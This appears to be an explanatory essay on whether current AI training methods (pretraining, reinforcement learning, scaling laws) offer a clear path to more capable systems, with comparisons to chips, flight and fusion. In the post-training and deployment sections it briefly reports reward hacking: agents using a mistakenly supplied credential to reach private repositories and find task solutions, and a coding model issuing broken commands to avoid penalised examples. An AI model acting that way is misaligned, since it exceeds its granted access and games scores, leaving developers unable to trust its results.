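# Do current AI technologies offer a clear technical path to more capable systems?

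## How today's most capable AI systems are built

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks. Their developers train them first on enormous collections of text, code and images, then by trial and error on tasks that a computer can score. When the finished systems run, they get extra computing time, software tools and access to outside information. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the strongest Chinese models all fit this description. Researchers disagree about whether continuing with these methods will produce much more capable systems or whether it will take something not yet discovered. Much of that disagreement is about what each stage adds.

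The leading companies publish little about how they build their models, so a university project is a better example. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models. The team also released the data, code and intermediate versions. Although the largest of the six is not the strongest model in the world (the paper acknowledges a gap on expert-level science questions), it went through the usual stages in the usual order.

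### Pretraining

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network that processes them is a transformer, a 2017 design used in nearly all language models. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "it" can come to reflect the noun it refers to. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token.

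Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, adjustable numbers that start out random. The university's largest model has about 375 billion weights but uses only about 23 billion for any one token, because most layers send the token to a few specialised sub-networks and skip the rest.

Pretraining adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The error on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. At *p* = 0.25 the error is about 1.39, at *p* = 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at *p* = 1 it is zero. The training program uses calculus to find which way to nudge each weight to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens of text and images for the model it describes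 in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

Grammar alone isn't enough to predict the next line of a proof, or the last word of "the capital of Mongolia is". Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers next-word prediction a special task because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world.

Some of the text is now synthetic. The university's software pipelines generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of it, including worked maths solutions and rewritten documents. A shorter stage, mid-training, then continues the same prediction exercise on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work. This stage also extends the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, to 512,000 tokens.

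Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. When given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because its training data also includes lists of questions.

### Post-training

The simplest remedy is fine-tuning, in which developers collect demonstrations of the behaviour they want and run the same next-token training on them. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses scores instead of demonstrations. The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training shifts the weights towards attempts that scored well. The scores for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) places at the start of the chatbot era, came from human preferences. More recently, developers have taken scores from verifiers, which check results automatically, for example by running software tests or comparing an answer with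 a known one.

Both the university team and DeepSeek use versions of a method with the forbidding name of group relative policy optimization. A small example shows most of what it does. Take one maths problem with a known answer and have the model write sixteen separate attempts. They differ because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. The verifier gives 1 to an attempt whose final answer is right and 0 to the others. Suppose four pass. The average score is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

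advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

A passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73. A failing one gets about −0.58. Training then makes every token in the four passing attempts more probable and every token in the twelve failing ones less probable, in proportion to those numbers, with some safeguards against lurching too far in one step. The same arithmetic for other outcomes:

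| Attempts that pass, out of 16 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no update | no update |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | no update | no update |

So a rare success has a large effect on training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. The credit is also crude, because every token in a passing attempt gets the same advantage, including those in a wrong turn that the model later corrected.

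If all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, the training program in *K2-Horizon* discards the group because it carries no information. RL of this kind can therefore only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. For this reason, *K2-Horizon* selected problems by difficulty, dropping those that the starting model solved at least seven times in eight and keeping 7,500 of the hardest that remained.

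Within that limit, the gains can be large. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied the method to a pretrained model without giving it any demonstrations of reasoning. The model made sixteen attempts at each question and was rewarded only for right answers and for following a fixed layout. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning also grew longer during training and came to include checking and second attempts, though the instructions had asked only for some reasoning followed by an answer.

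The university team has some evidence on whether the training added abilities or just made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. An office-work version of its model made 32 attempts at each training task. The chance that a single attempt succeeded rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share of tasks with at least one success rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain was in reliability, but the model also solved some tasks it had earlier failed in all 32 attempts. These tasks were used in training, so the results are only weak evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar work.

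The university trained five such specialists, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged their weights into one model with a calculation that takes a few minutes. It then did a final round of fine-tuning to improve what the merged model still did badly. DeepSeek also trains specialists, but in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) it combines them by training a single model to match their outputs.

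Because training depends so heavily on scoring, developers now spend much of their effort producing tasks that can be scored. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a training task as a problem, an environment to work in and a system for verifying the result, and DeepSeek trains its models to build all three. The company introduced no new post-training algorithm for that model. It credits essentially all of the improvement from post-training to tasks that were more numerous, more varied and easier to check. The verifier is the weak point, because a model trained this way will exploit gaps between the score and what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, the university team mistakenly gave its training environments a credential that opened its private code repositories, and agents used it to find the solutions to their tasks.

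The share of total computation that goes into this stage varies widely. In the university's project, pretraining still took most of it. By contrast, *Introducing Composer 1.5*, from the AI programming tools company Cursor, reports that post-training this coding model used more computation than pretraining its base model. OpenAI also seems to have emphasized post-training for a while. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a collection of the research group's findings, attributes GPT-5's smaller training budget, compared with GPT-4.5's, to a decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, credits post-training and RL with 18 months of gains in OpenAI's flagship models, all on one base model.

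Pretraining still matters. For its next model, Cursor further pretrained an open base model on code before RL. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower error in pretraining led to better results from RL.

### Running the model

After training, the weights normally stay fixed, or "frozen". If a user corrects a chatbot, the correction goes into the context window with the rest of the conversation. It affects later answers only while it stays there or if an outside program stores it and adds it back. Lasting improvement from experience, called continual learning, is a separate and largely unsolved problem.

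Cursor comes closest to an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that gathers billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current model, converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs tests and releases a new version, as often as every five hours. This retrains one shared model quickly, but the weights stay frozen within any single session. The process also created a new opportunity for reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued a broken command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

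A trained model can give better answers without changing its weights if it uses more computation when answering, known as test-time compute. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps allows more computation and records partial results for later steps to use. Epoch AI judged the move to models that reason this way to be as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Generating several answers and choosing the most common one also helps, and raised DeepSeek's score on the AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%. DeepSeek's newer model accepts an effort setting from 1 to 100, which works because training penalised long reasoning more heavily at lower settings.

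The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning (RL) improves models mainly by helping them make productive use of longer outputs, which makes each use more expensive. Epoch AI accepts much of this, but replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly and that there is little data on how RL scales.

An agent is a model in a loop. The model outputs a command in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the context window before the model continues. The search specialist in *K2-Horizon* had three commands. One sends a query and returns short extracts from up to ten documents, another fetches the full text of a page, and the third submits the final answer. Searching for information in this way is called retrieval, and it lets a model use facts that its weights don't hold. By the end of training, about 84% of the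 tokens in a typical search came from the tools, and the longest searches were reaching the limit of the context window. To handle that limit, Cursor trains its model to write a summary when space runs out and continue from there.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the test organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

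Several agents can also divide a job, as in DeepSeek's pipeline for creating programming tasks. One agent picks a software project and designs a task, another sets up the environment, several more attempt the task, an inspector looks for errors and loopholes, and a repairer fixes what the inspector finds. Such systems often rely on written instructions to models that developers trained to work alone. Epoch AI expects that to change, and small experiments have started. *s³* (2026) used RL to train teams of four small models that exchange messages, alongside matched models that trained alone.

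### What the systems can do, and what "more capable" means

Today's AI systems have produced impressive results, but their abilities are uneven. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists recent work by AI systems, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* records a rise from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026 on one coding benchmark. Yet according to OpenAI figures collected by AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of agents. The model led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and trailed it in software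 engineering. *From AGI to ASI* names continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear practical limits of today's models.

With Astra's release, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that for him, artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said much the same. Neither defined AGI. Musser points out that AI met some older definitions years ago. By others, it still lacks essential parts.

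Genewein and colleagues offer definitions that are at least firm enough to argue about. An AGI, in their usage, is a system roughly as intelligent as a single human being: at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Because current models already exceed people at many things, the first AGI would be superhuman in a good many respects and merely average in its weakest ones. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much further off on the same scale. It has to exceed large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a minimum they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and a machine that reliably does better in perhaps a tenth of the time. (The date is there to stop the experts from building an ASI and handing it the problem.)

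"More capable systems" can therefore mean next year's model, AGI, or ASI. A method that clearly leads to next year's model could still fail to reach AGI, and evidence that it can reach AGI would not explain most of the progress still needed to reach ASI.

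## What would make a technical path clear

Engineers have no standard test for whether the path to a goal is clear. The definition used here is a working one, made for this question and not taken from any source. A path is clear to the degree that:

- engineers can name the next steps;
- they can predict roughly what a step will gain before they pay for it;
- they can get the inputs, such as money, materials, data and skilled people;
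- they would notice if a step failed.

Naming the steps is easy, but companies also need to predict whether a step will work if they are to commit a billion dollars to it. Failure can be hard to notice because a language model that finds a loophole in its tests gets the same score as one that has learned the task. Each condition also has to be judged for a particular target.

Knowing that something is physically possible is much weaker than having a clear path to it. The sun shows that fusion releases energy, and the human brain shows that matter can be intelligent, but neither shows how to build a fusion power plant or an intelligent machine. A clear path doesn't require a forecast date. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. Smooth progress doesn't make a path clear, because it can depend for decades on discoveries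 that nobody could have counted on.

### Chips, flight and fusion

In the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), 839 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States set out the semiconductor industry's technical path as a series of targets for the next 15 years. The targets described what chipmakers would have to be able to do to keep up with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every 18 months. The experts coloured a target white if manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow if they knew of one, and red if they knew of none. Most of the red areas began within five years. The contributors called them the "Red Brick Wall" and warned readers not to treat any number as certain, whatever its colour.

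Many of the next steps were specific. A transistor is a switch, and by 2001 the insulating layer inside it had become so thin that current leaked through. The roadmap lists a new insulating material for around 2005 and a transistor with more than one gate, or a gate wrapped around it, for about 2007. Intel shipped processors with the new insulator in 2007 and with a wrapped gate in 2012. The industry had named the right steps, but they arrived two to five years later than it predicted.

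The roadmap predicted transistor counts well for a 15-year forecast, but its prediction for clock speed was far too high. It forecast that the number of transistors on a high-performance processor would rise from 276 million in 2001 to 8.8 billion in 2016. A 22-core server processor that Intel released in 2016 had about 7.2 billion, on a chip 50% larger than the roadmap assumed. The roadmap also forecast that clock speed, the rate at which a processor takes its steps, would rise from 1.7 GHz to 28.8 GHz over the same period. Desktop processors in 2016 ran at about 4 GHz.

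Clock speed had relied on a separate regularity called Dennard scaling, in which each transistor gets faster and uses less power as it shrinks. *Economics after Moore's Law* dates the breakdown to around 2004, when speeds hit a physical limit although transistors were still shrinking. The problem was heat, which a *Nature* article quoted in HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore's Law…Sort of* (2016) describes as unavoidable when engineers pack in more and more circuitry. The forecast had looked good until then. The forecast for 2004 was 4.0 GHz, and Intel's fastest desktop processor that year ran at 3.8 GHz.

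The 2001 contributors already found it hard to imagine how the industry could afford the historical rise in factory and equipment costs for another 15 years. Vice's *Moore's Law Is About To Be Reborn* reports that the 2015 edition predicted that shrinking transistors would stop being economically worthwhile in 2021. By the time of that edition, Intel had delayed its next generation of transistors from 2016 to late 2017, and the industry was scrapping the roadmap, as MIT Technology Review reported. Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors after 2021, though more slowly and at greater expense, so forecasts of the end of a path can also be wrong.

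The semiconductor industry also had to change how it measured progress. For about twenty years it had tracked everyone's pace with a single number, the spacing of the wires on memory chips. The 2005 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* dropped that number as the main indicator because processors and flash memory were now advancing at their own speeds.

Some of the predictability came from the roadmap itself. Gordon Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew that any of them that didn't keep pace would fall behind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) quotes him to argue that AI forecasts also attract money and talent, which can help the forecasts come true. But shared targets don't guarantee progress, since the whole chip industry worked to the same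 ones and still didn't reach the targeted clock speed of 28.8 GHz.

The path to powered flight went from unclear to clear in little more than a year. By the summer of 1901, the Wright brothers knew they needed wings, a means of control and an engine. But their glider that year produced about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures, so they could not predict how a new wing would perform. They built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 wing shapes. Their 1902 glider flew about as calculated, and they could steer it. Only the engine and propellers remained, and they could now calculate the size of each. They worked out that they needed about 8 horsepower, had an engine built that gave 12, and flew in December 1903.

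Their rival Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had far more money. He had flown unpiloted models successfully, and he built a larger version to carry a man. It fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903.

Controlled fusion had a precise goal early on. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated how hot, dense and well insulated a gas must be to release more energy than it takes to heat, but nobody knew how to build a machine that could reach those conditions. Early machines lost heat much faster than theory predicted, and in 1958 the British team running a machine called ZETA announced signs of fusion, then withdrew the claim within months. By the 1990s most of the effort had gone into the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, and physicists had fitted a formula to results from many tokamaks to predict how well a larger one would hold its heat. On that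 basis, ITER, an international tokamak in France, should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating.

Since then, the inputs have been the problem. ITER's partners signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch the machine on about ten years later. In 2024 its managers postponed the first experiments with full fusion fuel to 2039. Even if ITER works perfectly, a power station will also need walls that survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to produce its own fuel.

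| Case | Next steps named? | Gains predictable? | Inputs available? | Failure noticeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2001, a few years ahead | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips in 2001, 15 years ahead | Partly | Transistor counts yes, clock speeds no | In doubt | Yes |
| Flight, summer 1901 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flight, late 1902 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fusion, late 1950s | No | No | For experiments only | Yes, after some months |
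| Fusion since the 1990s | Yes, as far as net energy | Roughly | Slowly and at great cost | Yes |

AI differs most in the last column. Engineers could measure a clock speed, time a flight or count neutrons, but they have no comparable instrument for general intelligence.

### Continuation and sufficiency

In a study for RAND, an American research organisation, Sarma and colleagues ask two questions about current AI methods. The first, continuation, is whether the methods will keep producing gains as developers put more in. The second, sufficiency, is whether those gains will lead all the way to AGI, which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They call this arguably the central disagreement in forecasting AGI. Gains could continue without being sufficient, just as a fusion machine can improve for decades without becoming a power station.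 Language models did most of the drafting of the study, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

The case for answering yes to both starts with scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and computation. The formulas have held over several orders of magnitude, and nobody has a principled reason to expect them to fail at a particular scale. Synthetic data can make up for a shortage of human text. One training process also produces ability in coding, medicine and mathematics, so supporters infer that the models are learning something general.

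Sarma and colleagues call the opposing view "plateau and insufficiency", but the people who hold it disagree considerably with each other. Some expect a few targeted inventions to be enough. Others think today's models lack something basic, such as an internal model of how the world works or a grasp of cause and effect. An earlier RAND paper, according to AEI's summary, argued against the idea that enlarging language models would be enough to reach AGI.

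The label also hides an important view, that scaling will keep improving models but won't be enough. The title of Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* sums it up. Better models over the next few years won't change the minds of people who hold this view, because they already expect them.

RAND sorts the experts into three types. "Scaling maximalists", such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect current designs and AI-assisted research to yield AGI by the early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think that deep learning is a sound foundation but needs significant additions, though some of the more sceptical among them expect it to stop yielding progress altogether. This group includes the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who has proposed his own alternative design. "Economic skeptics" mostly disagree with the others about how quickly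 the economy will change. They may accept that capable systems are coming soon but still expect the economic change to take decades.

To settle the question, RAND would look at models whose training costs $10 billion or more. The useful evidence would be their performance on tasks unlike anything in training, problems that need causal reasoning, and long jobs with many dependent steps. If models became robust at these, that would support continuation and sufficiency, but if they stayed brittle despite a huge increase in computation, the case for a missing part would be stronger. Higher benchmark scores wouldn't settle the question, because both camps expect them.

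This is the right kind of evidence, but it will be hard to interpret. Developers change their methods from one model to the next, so a success at the $10 billion scale might come from a new training technique rather than the extra spending. The surrounding software also matters, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which makes it hard to tell whether the model already had an ability or the engineers supplied it. Sarma and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out how to design tests that separate real generalisation from clever interpolation between known examples. They also say the field might be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence. If so, more data might not settle the argument.

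The distance to AGI is also hard to judge. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

### Evolution or paradigm shift

If current AI methods are missing something, it matters a great deal whether researchers can supply it by extending those methods or need a paradigm shift. In their Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues see relatively broad agreement that current methods won't reach human-level AGI without changes. The gaps they list are nearly unlimited context, working memory, continual learning and reliable decision-making in interactive settings. Yet they count work on those gaps as evolution of current methods, because many researchers are already pursuing it on the biggest models. A paradigm shift would be a more drastic change, such as a completely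 new architecture or way of optimising the network. They expect shifts mainly when evolution reaches its limits, and consider them nearly impossible to predict.

The distinction between evolution and a shift is useful but not sharp. Genewein and colleagues count Mamba and S4, which process text without the transformer's attention, as evolution, though replacing attention is a fairly large change of architecture. They list explicit representations of the world as a possible shift, but "robust internal world models" as part of the evolution. Their test also depends partly on how many people work on a topic, so one that looks like evolution now, with thousands of people working on it, might have looked like a shift ten years earlier.

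The reasoning models of 2024 are a good test of what counts as the current paradigm. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September of that year. It wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. Within months, DeepSeek got similar results by training an existing transformer. Developers had kept the transformer architecture and pretraining, but they could now improve a model's abilities by using more computation for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead of building a larger model. Genewein and colleagues place this approach within the current paradigm, but note that it expands capabilities to some degree independently of model size.

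By their definition that is correct, and o1 was an evolution, but the path to it wasn't necessarily clear beforehand. In 2023, a well-informed researcher could have named the step, since prompting a model to work through intermediate steps was already known to help and reinforcement learning was decades old. But there was no public curve from which to predict the size of the gain. OpenAI published one with o1, showing that accuracy rose with both more training and more thinking time, and this made the next steps much clearer for tasks with checkable answers. The Wrights' wind tunnel similarly helped them predict how a full-size wing would perform before they built it.

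Optimists can cite this episode because current methods absorbed a new part without trouble, while sceptics can cite it because enlarging pretrained models had not been enough and somebody had to find something else. But if "current methods" expands to include every new invention, the optimists' claim that current methods are sufficient can never be wrong. The term therefore has to mean the methods developers practise in 2026, and anything later has to count as an addition.

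Researchers have no shortage of candidates for the next one. Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025), in *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, survey several channels through which algorithms might improve, along with signs that would indicate progress. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that systems of many cooperating agents are the foreseeable path to AGI. They back this with mathematics. Suppose a learner has to cover a problem with *D* independent dimensions, and its error after *N* examples shrinks in proportion to

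*N*^(−1/*D*)

Halving the error then takes 2^*D* times as many examples, or about a million times as many with 20 dimensions. If the problem is split into separate tasks with five dimensions each, and every task has its own specialist, halving each specialist's error takes only 32 times as many examples.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends mostly on the assumptions. Liao and colleagues assume that the tasks divide cleanly and that each problem reaches the right specialist with negligible error, but deciding how to divide a messy job is often the hard part. They also compare the team with a single model that ignores any structure in its data, whereas real models use that structure and many already route tokens to specialised sub-networks. The paper proposes a next step and gives a reason to try it, but a developer can't use it to predict what a thousand agents will achieve next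 year that one cannot.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that the field kept making one particular mistake. Following the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, he called it the first-step fallacy. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers succeed at an early part of the problem.
2. They call this a first step, which assumes that the same route has a last step.
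3. But the route may contain a serious obstacle that the early part did not reveal.
4. So the early success does not show that the route reaches the goal.

Dreyfus compared extrapolating from success in AI to climbing a hill and concluding that one will reach the sky by carrying on. He also made the stronger claim that if the goal might be impossible, there is no reason to believe that researchers are making progress towards it, and that talk of incremental progress may make no sense.

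History supports his point about hidden obstacles. Transformer recounts that in the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. Rule-based programs had real successes, but today's AI developed from neural networks instead. Similarly, Langley's model aircraft flew, but his full-size aircraft did not.

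AI researchers accused Dreyfus of fallacies in return. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, subtitled his 1968 memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* "A Budget of Fallacies". But finding mistakes in an argument against a technical path doesn't show that the path leads to more capable systems.

A better reply grants that early success proves nothing and asks how much evidence it provides. That depends on how likely the same success would be on a route that goes nowhere. Take someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods lead to AGI, and suppose that a model passes a test which any method on the right route would pass. If a dead-end method would also pass 90% of the time, the chance should rise only to 53%:

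0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

If a dead-end method would pass only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives 83%. A climber who reaches the top of a hill has learned almost nothing about whether climbing can reach the sky, because the climb would have gone just as well if it couldn't. The Wrights learned a lot from the 1902 glider because it tested the part of the problem most likely to defeat them.

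So Dreyfus's warning holds, but his stronger conclusion doesn't. Another point on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence that the current path leads all the way to the goal. It is much stronger evidence when a system does something that sceptics predicted its kind could never do, provided it didn't exploit a loophole. No amount of early success can completely rule out the possibility that every test so far has missed the real obstacle.

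### The argument for a clear path

The case that today's technologies offer a clear path to much more capable systems needs these claims:

1. Gains will continue as developers put more into current methods.
2. The inputs will last long enough.
3. The gains will reach the target.
4. If a part is missing, known kinds of research can find it.

The argument requires gains to continue and inputs to last, whatever the target. It doesn't require those gains to reach the target by themselves, as long as researchers can find what is missing. How likely they are to find it depends on whether the missing part is an evolution or a paradigm shift. People are already working on evolutions, although o1 shows that the benefit of one can be unknown until someone tries it. A paradigm shift might arrive next year or in thirty years. AI systems might speed up the search, but Sarma and colleagues describe a strong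 sceptical view on which current designs can neither reach AGI nor invent the designs that could. People would then have to make the breakthrough themselves.

The considerations that matter most change again if the target is ASI. Genewein and colleagues consider a case where developers already have human-level AGI and can run millions or billions of copies, each much faster than a person. They find it hard to deny that this would amount to ASI, even if no single copy were smarter than a human. They therefore suggest that the central question in getting from AGI to ASI may be whether scaling can continue for long enough.

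## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

The best evidence that gains will continue is that developers can forecast part of the result of a training run before they pay for it. They train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results, and use it to calculate how well a model hundreds of times more expensive will perform. These formulas, called scaling laws, are most accurate for a model's error in predicting text. People buy models for other abilities, so most of the doubt is about how much a lower error improves those.

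### The pretraining formula

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error falls smoothly as its size, data and computation grow. They recommended that developers with ten times the computation make their model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers trained very large models on relatively little text, which turned out to be a mistake. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights and found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Kaplan's team had used mostly smaller models. They had also used the same training schedule for every run, which made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to be.

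The 2022 formula is

L = E + A/*N*^α + B/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, the average of −log *p* over all the tokens. *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next token. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of weights, and the third is the loss added by training for a limited time on a limited sample. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that the researchers fit to their runs.

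The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so splitting a tenfold increase in computation evenly between *N* and *D* multiplies each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The last column below converts the loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the right token.

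| Computation | Weights | Tokens | Loss | Loss above E | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.25 | 14.4% |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 0.17 | 15.5% |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.12 | 16.3% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 1.69 | 0 | 18.5% |

Halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about a hundred times as much computation. Small differences in loss can still matter a lot. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same computation as Chinchilla but had four times as many weights and was trained on far less text. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only about 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

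The constants needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which a lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed, and that rounding had made the published version worse. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these, the worked example starts at 1.97 and falls to 1.92. More importantly, Chinchilla is now 0.16 above the floor instead of 0.25, so refitting alone removed more than a third of the apparent room for improvement.

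The refit supported the practical advice, however. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla, and the new ones imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best ratio changes with computation *C*:

*D*/*N* ∝ *C*^((α − β)/(α + β))

If the two exponents are nearly equal, the power is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for achieving a low training loss on a fixed budget. Companies that expect many users often train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* was trained on about 650 tokens for every weight it uses to process any one token.

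A formula can fit past training runs well and still predict new ones badly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula described the original runs well when fitted to all of them. It predicted the larger runs noticeably worse when fitted only to runs that used less computation, with a fiftyfold gap between the two groups. Their alternative, which models the training process step by step, predicted losses better at up to 1,000 times the computation of the runs it was fitted to, though they tested it only on models of at most two billion weights.

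The most impressive forecast so far comes from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. Marin trained its Delphi models with progressively larger amounts of computation. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of these models, the team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it. The forecast used 1/300 as much computation as the training run and came within 0.2% of the actual loss.

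The reliability of a scaling law depends in large part on how carefully the small models are tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each model size. They couldn't fit a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They used models of only 4 to 34 million weights, so their result contradicts the earlier view that models below about 100 million weights are too small for fitting scaling laws. They still warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

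### From loss to test scores

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, which they called emergent, seemed to appear suddenly. On certain tasks, small models scored no better than chance and models above some size did well. If abilities arrive like this, researchers can't predict them from a smooth loss curve.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump can come from the scoring. Take an answer ten tokens long that counts only if every token is right, and suppose that each token has the same independent chance of being right:

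| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column improves steadily, while the right one stays near zero and then rises sharply. Marin's models show the same pattern. Below about 10²¹ training operations, their test scores stay near chance even though the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

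This explains many of the jumps, but users still need the whole answer to be correct. Scores on some tasks also still jump when researchers switch to a more gradual metric, as Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed predictable improvement as pretraining loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, got worse, rose and fell, were noisy or showed no trend. Results on the same test could also differ between research groups. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's.

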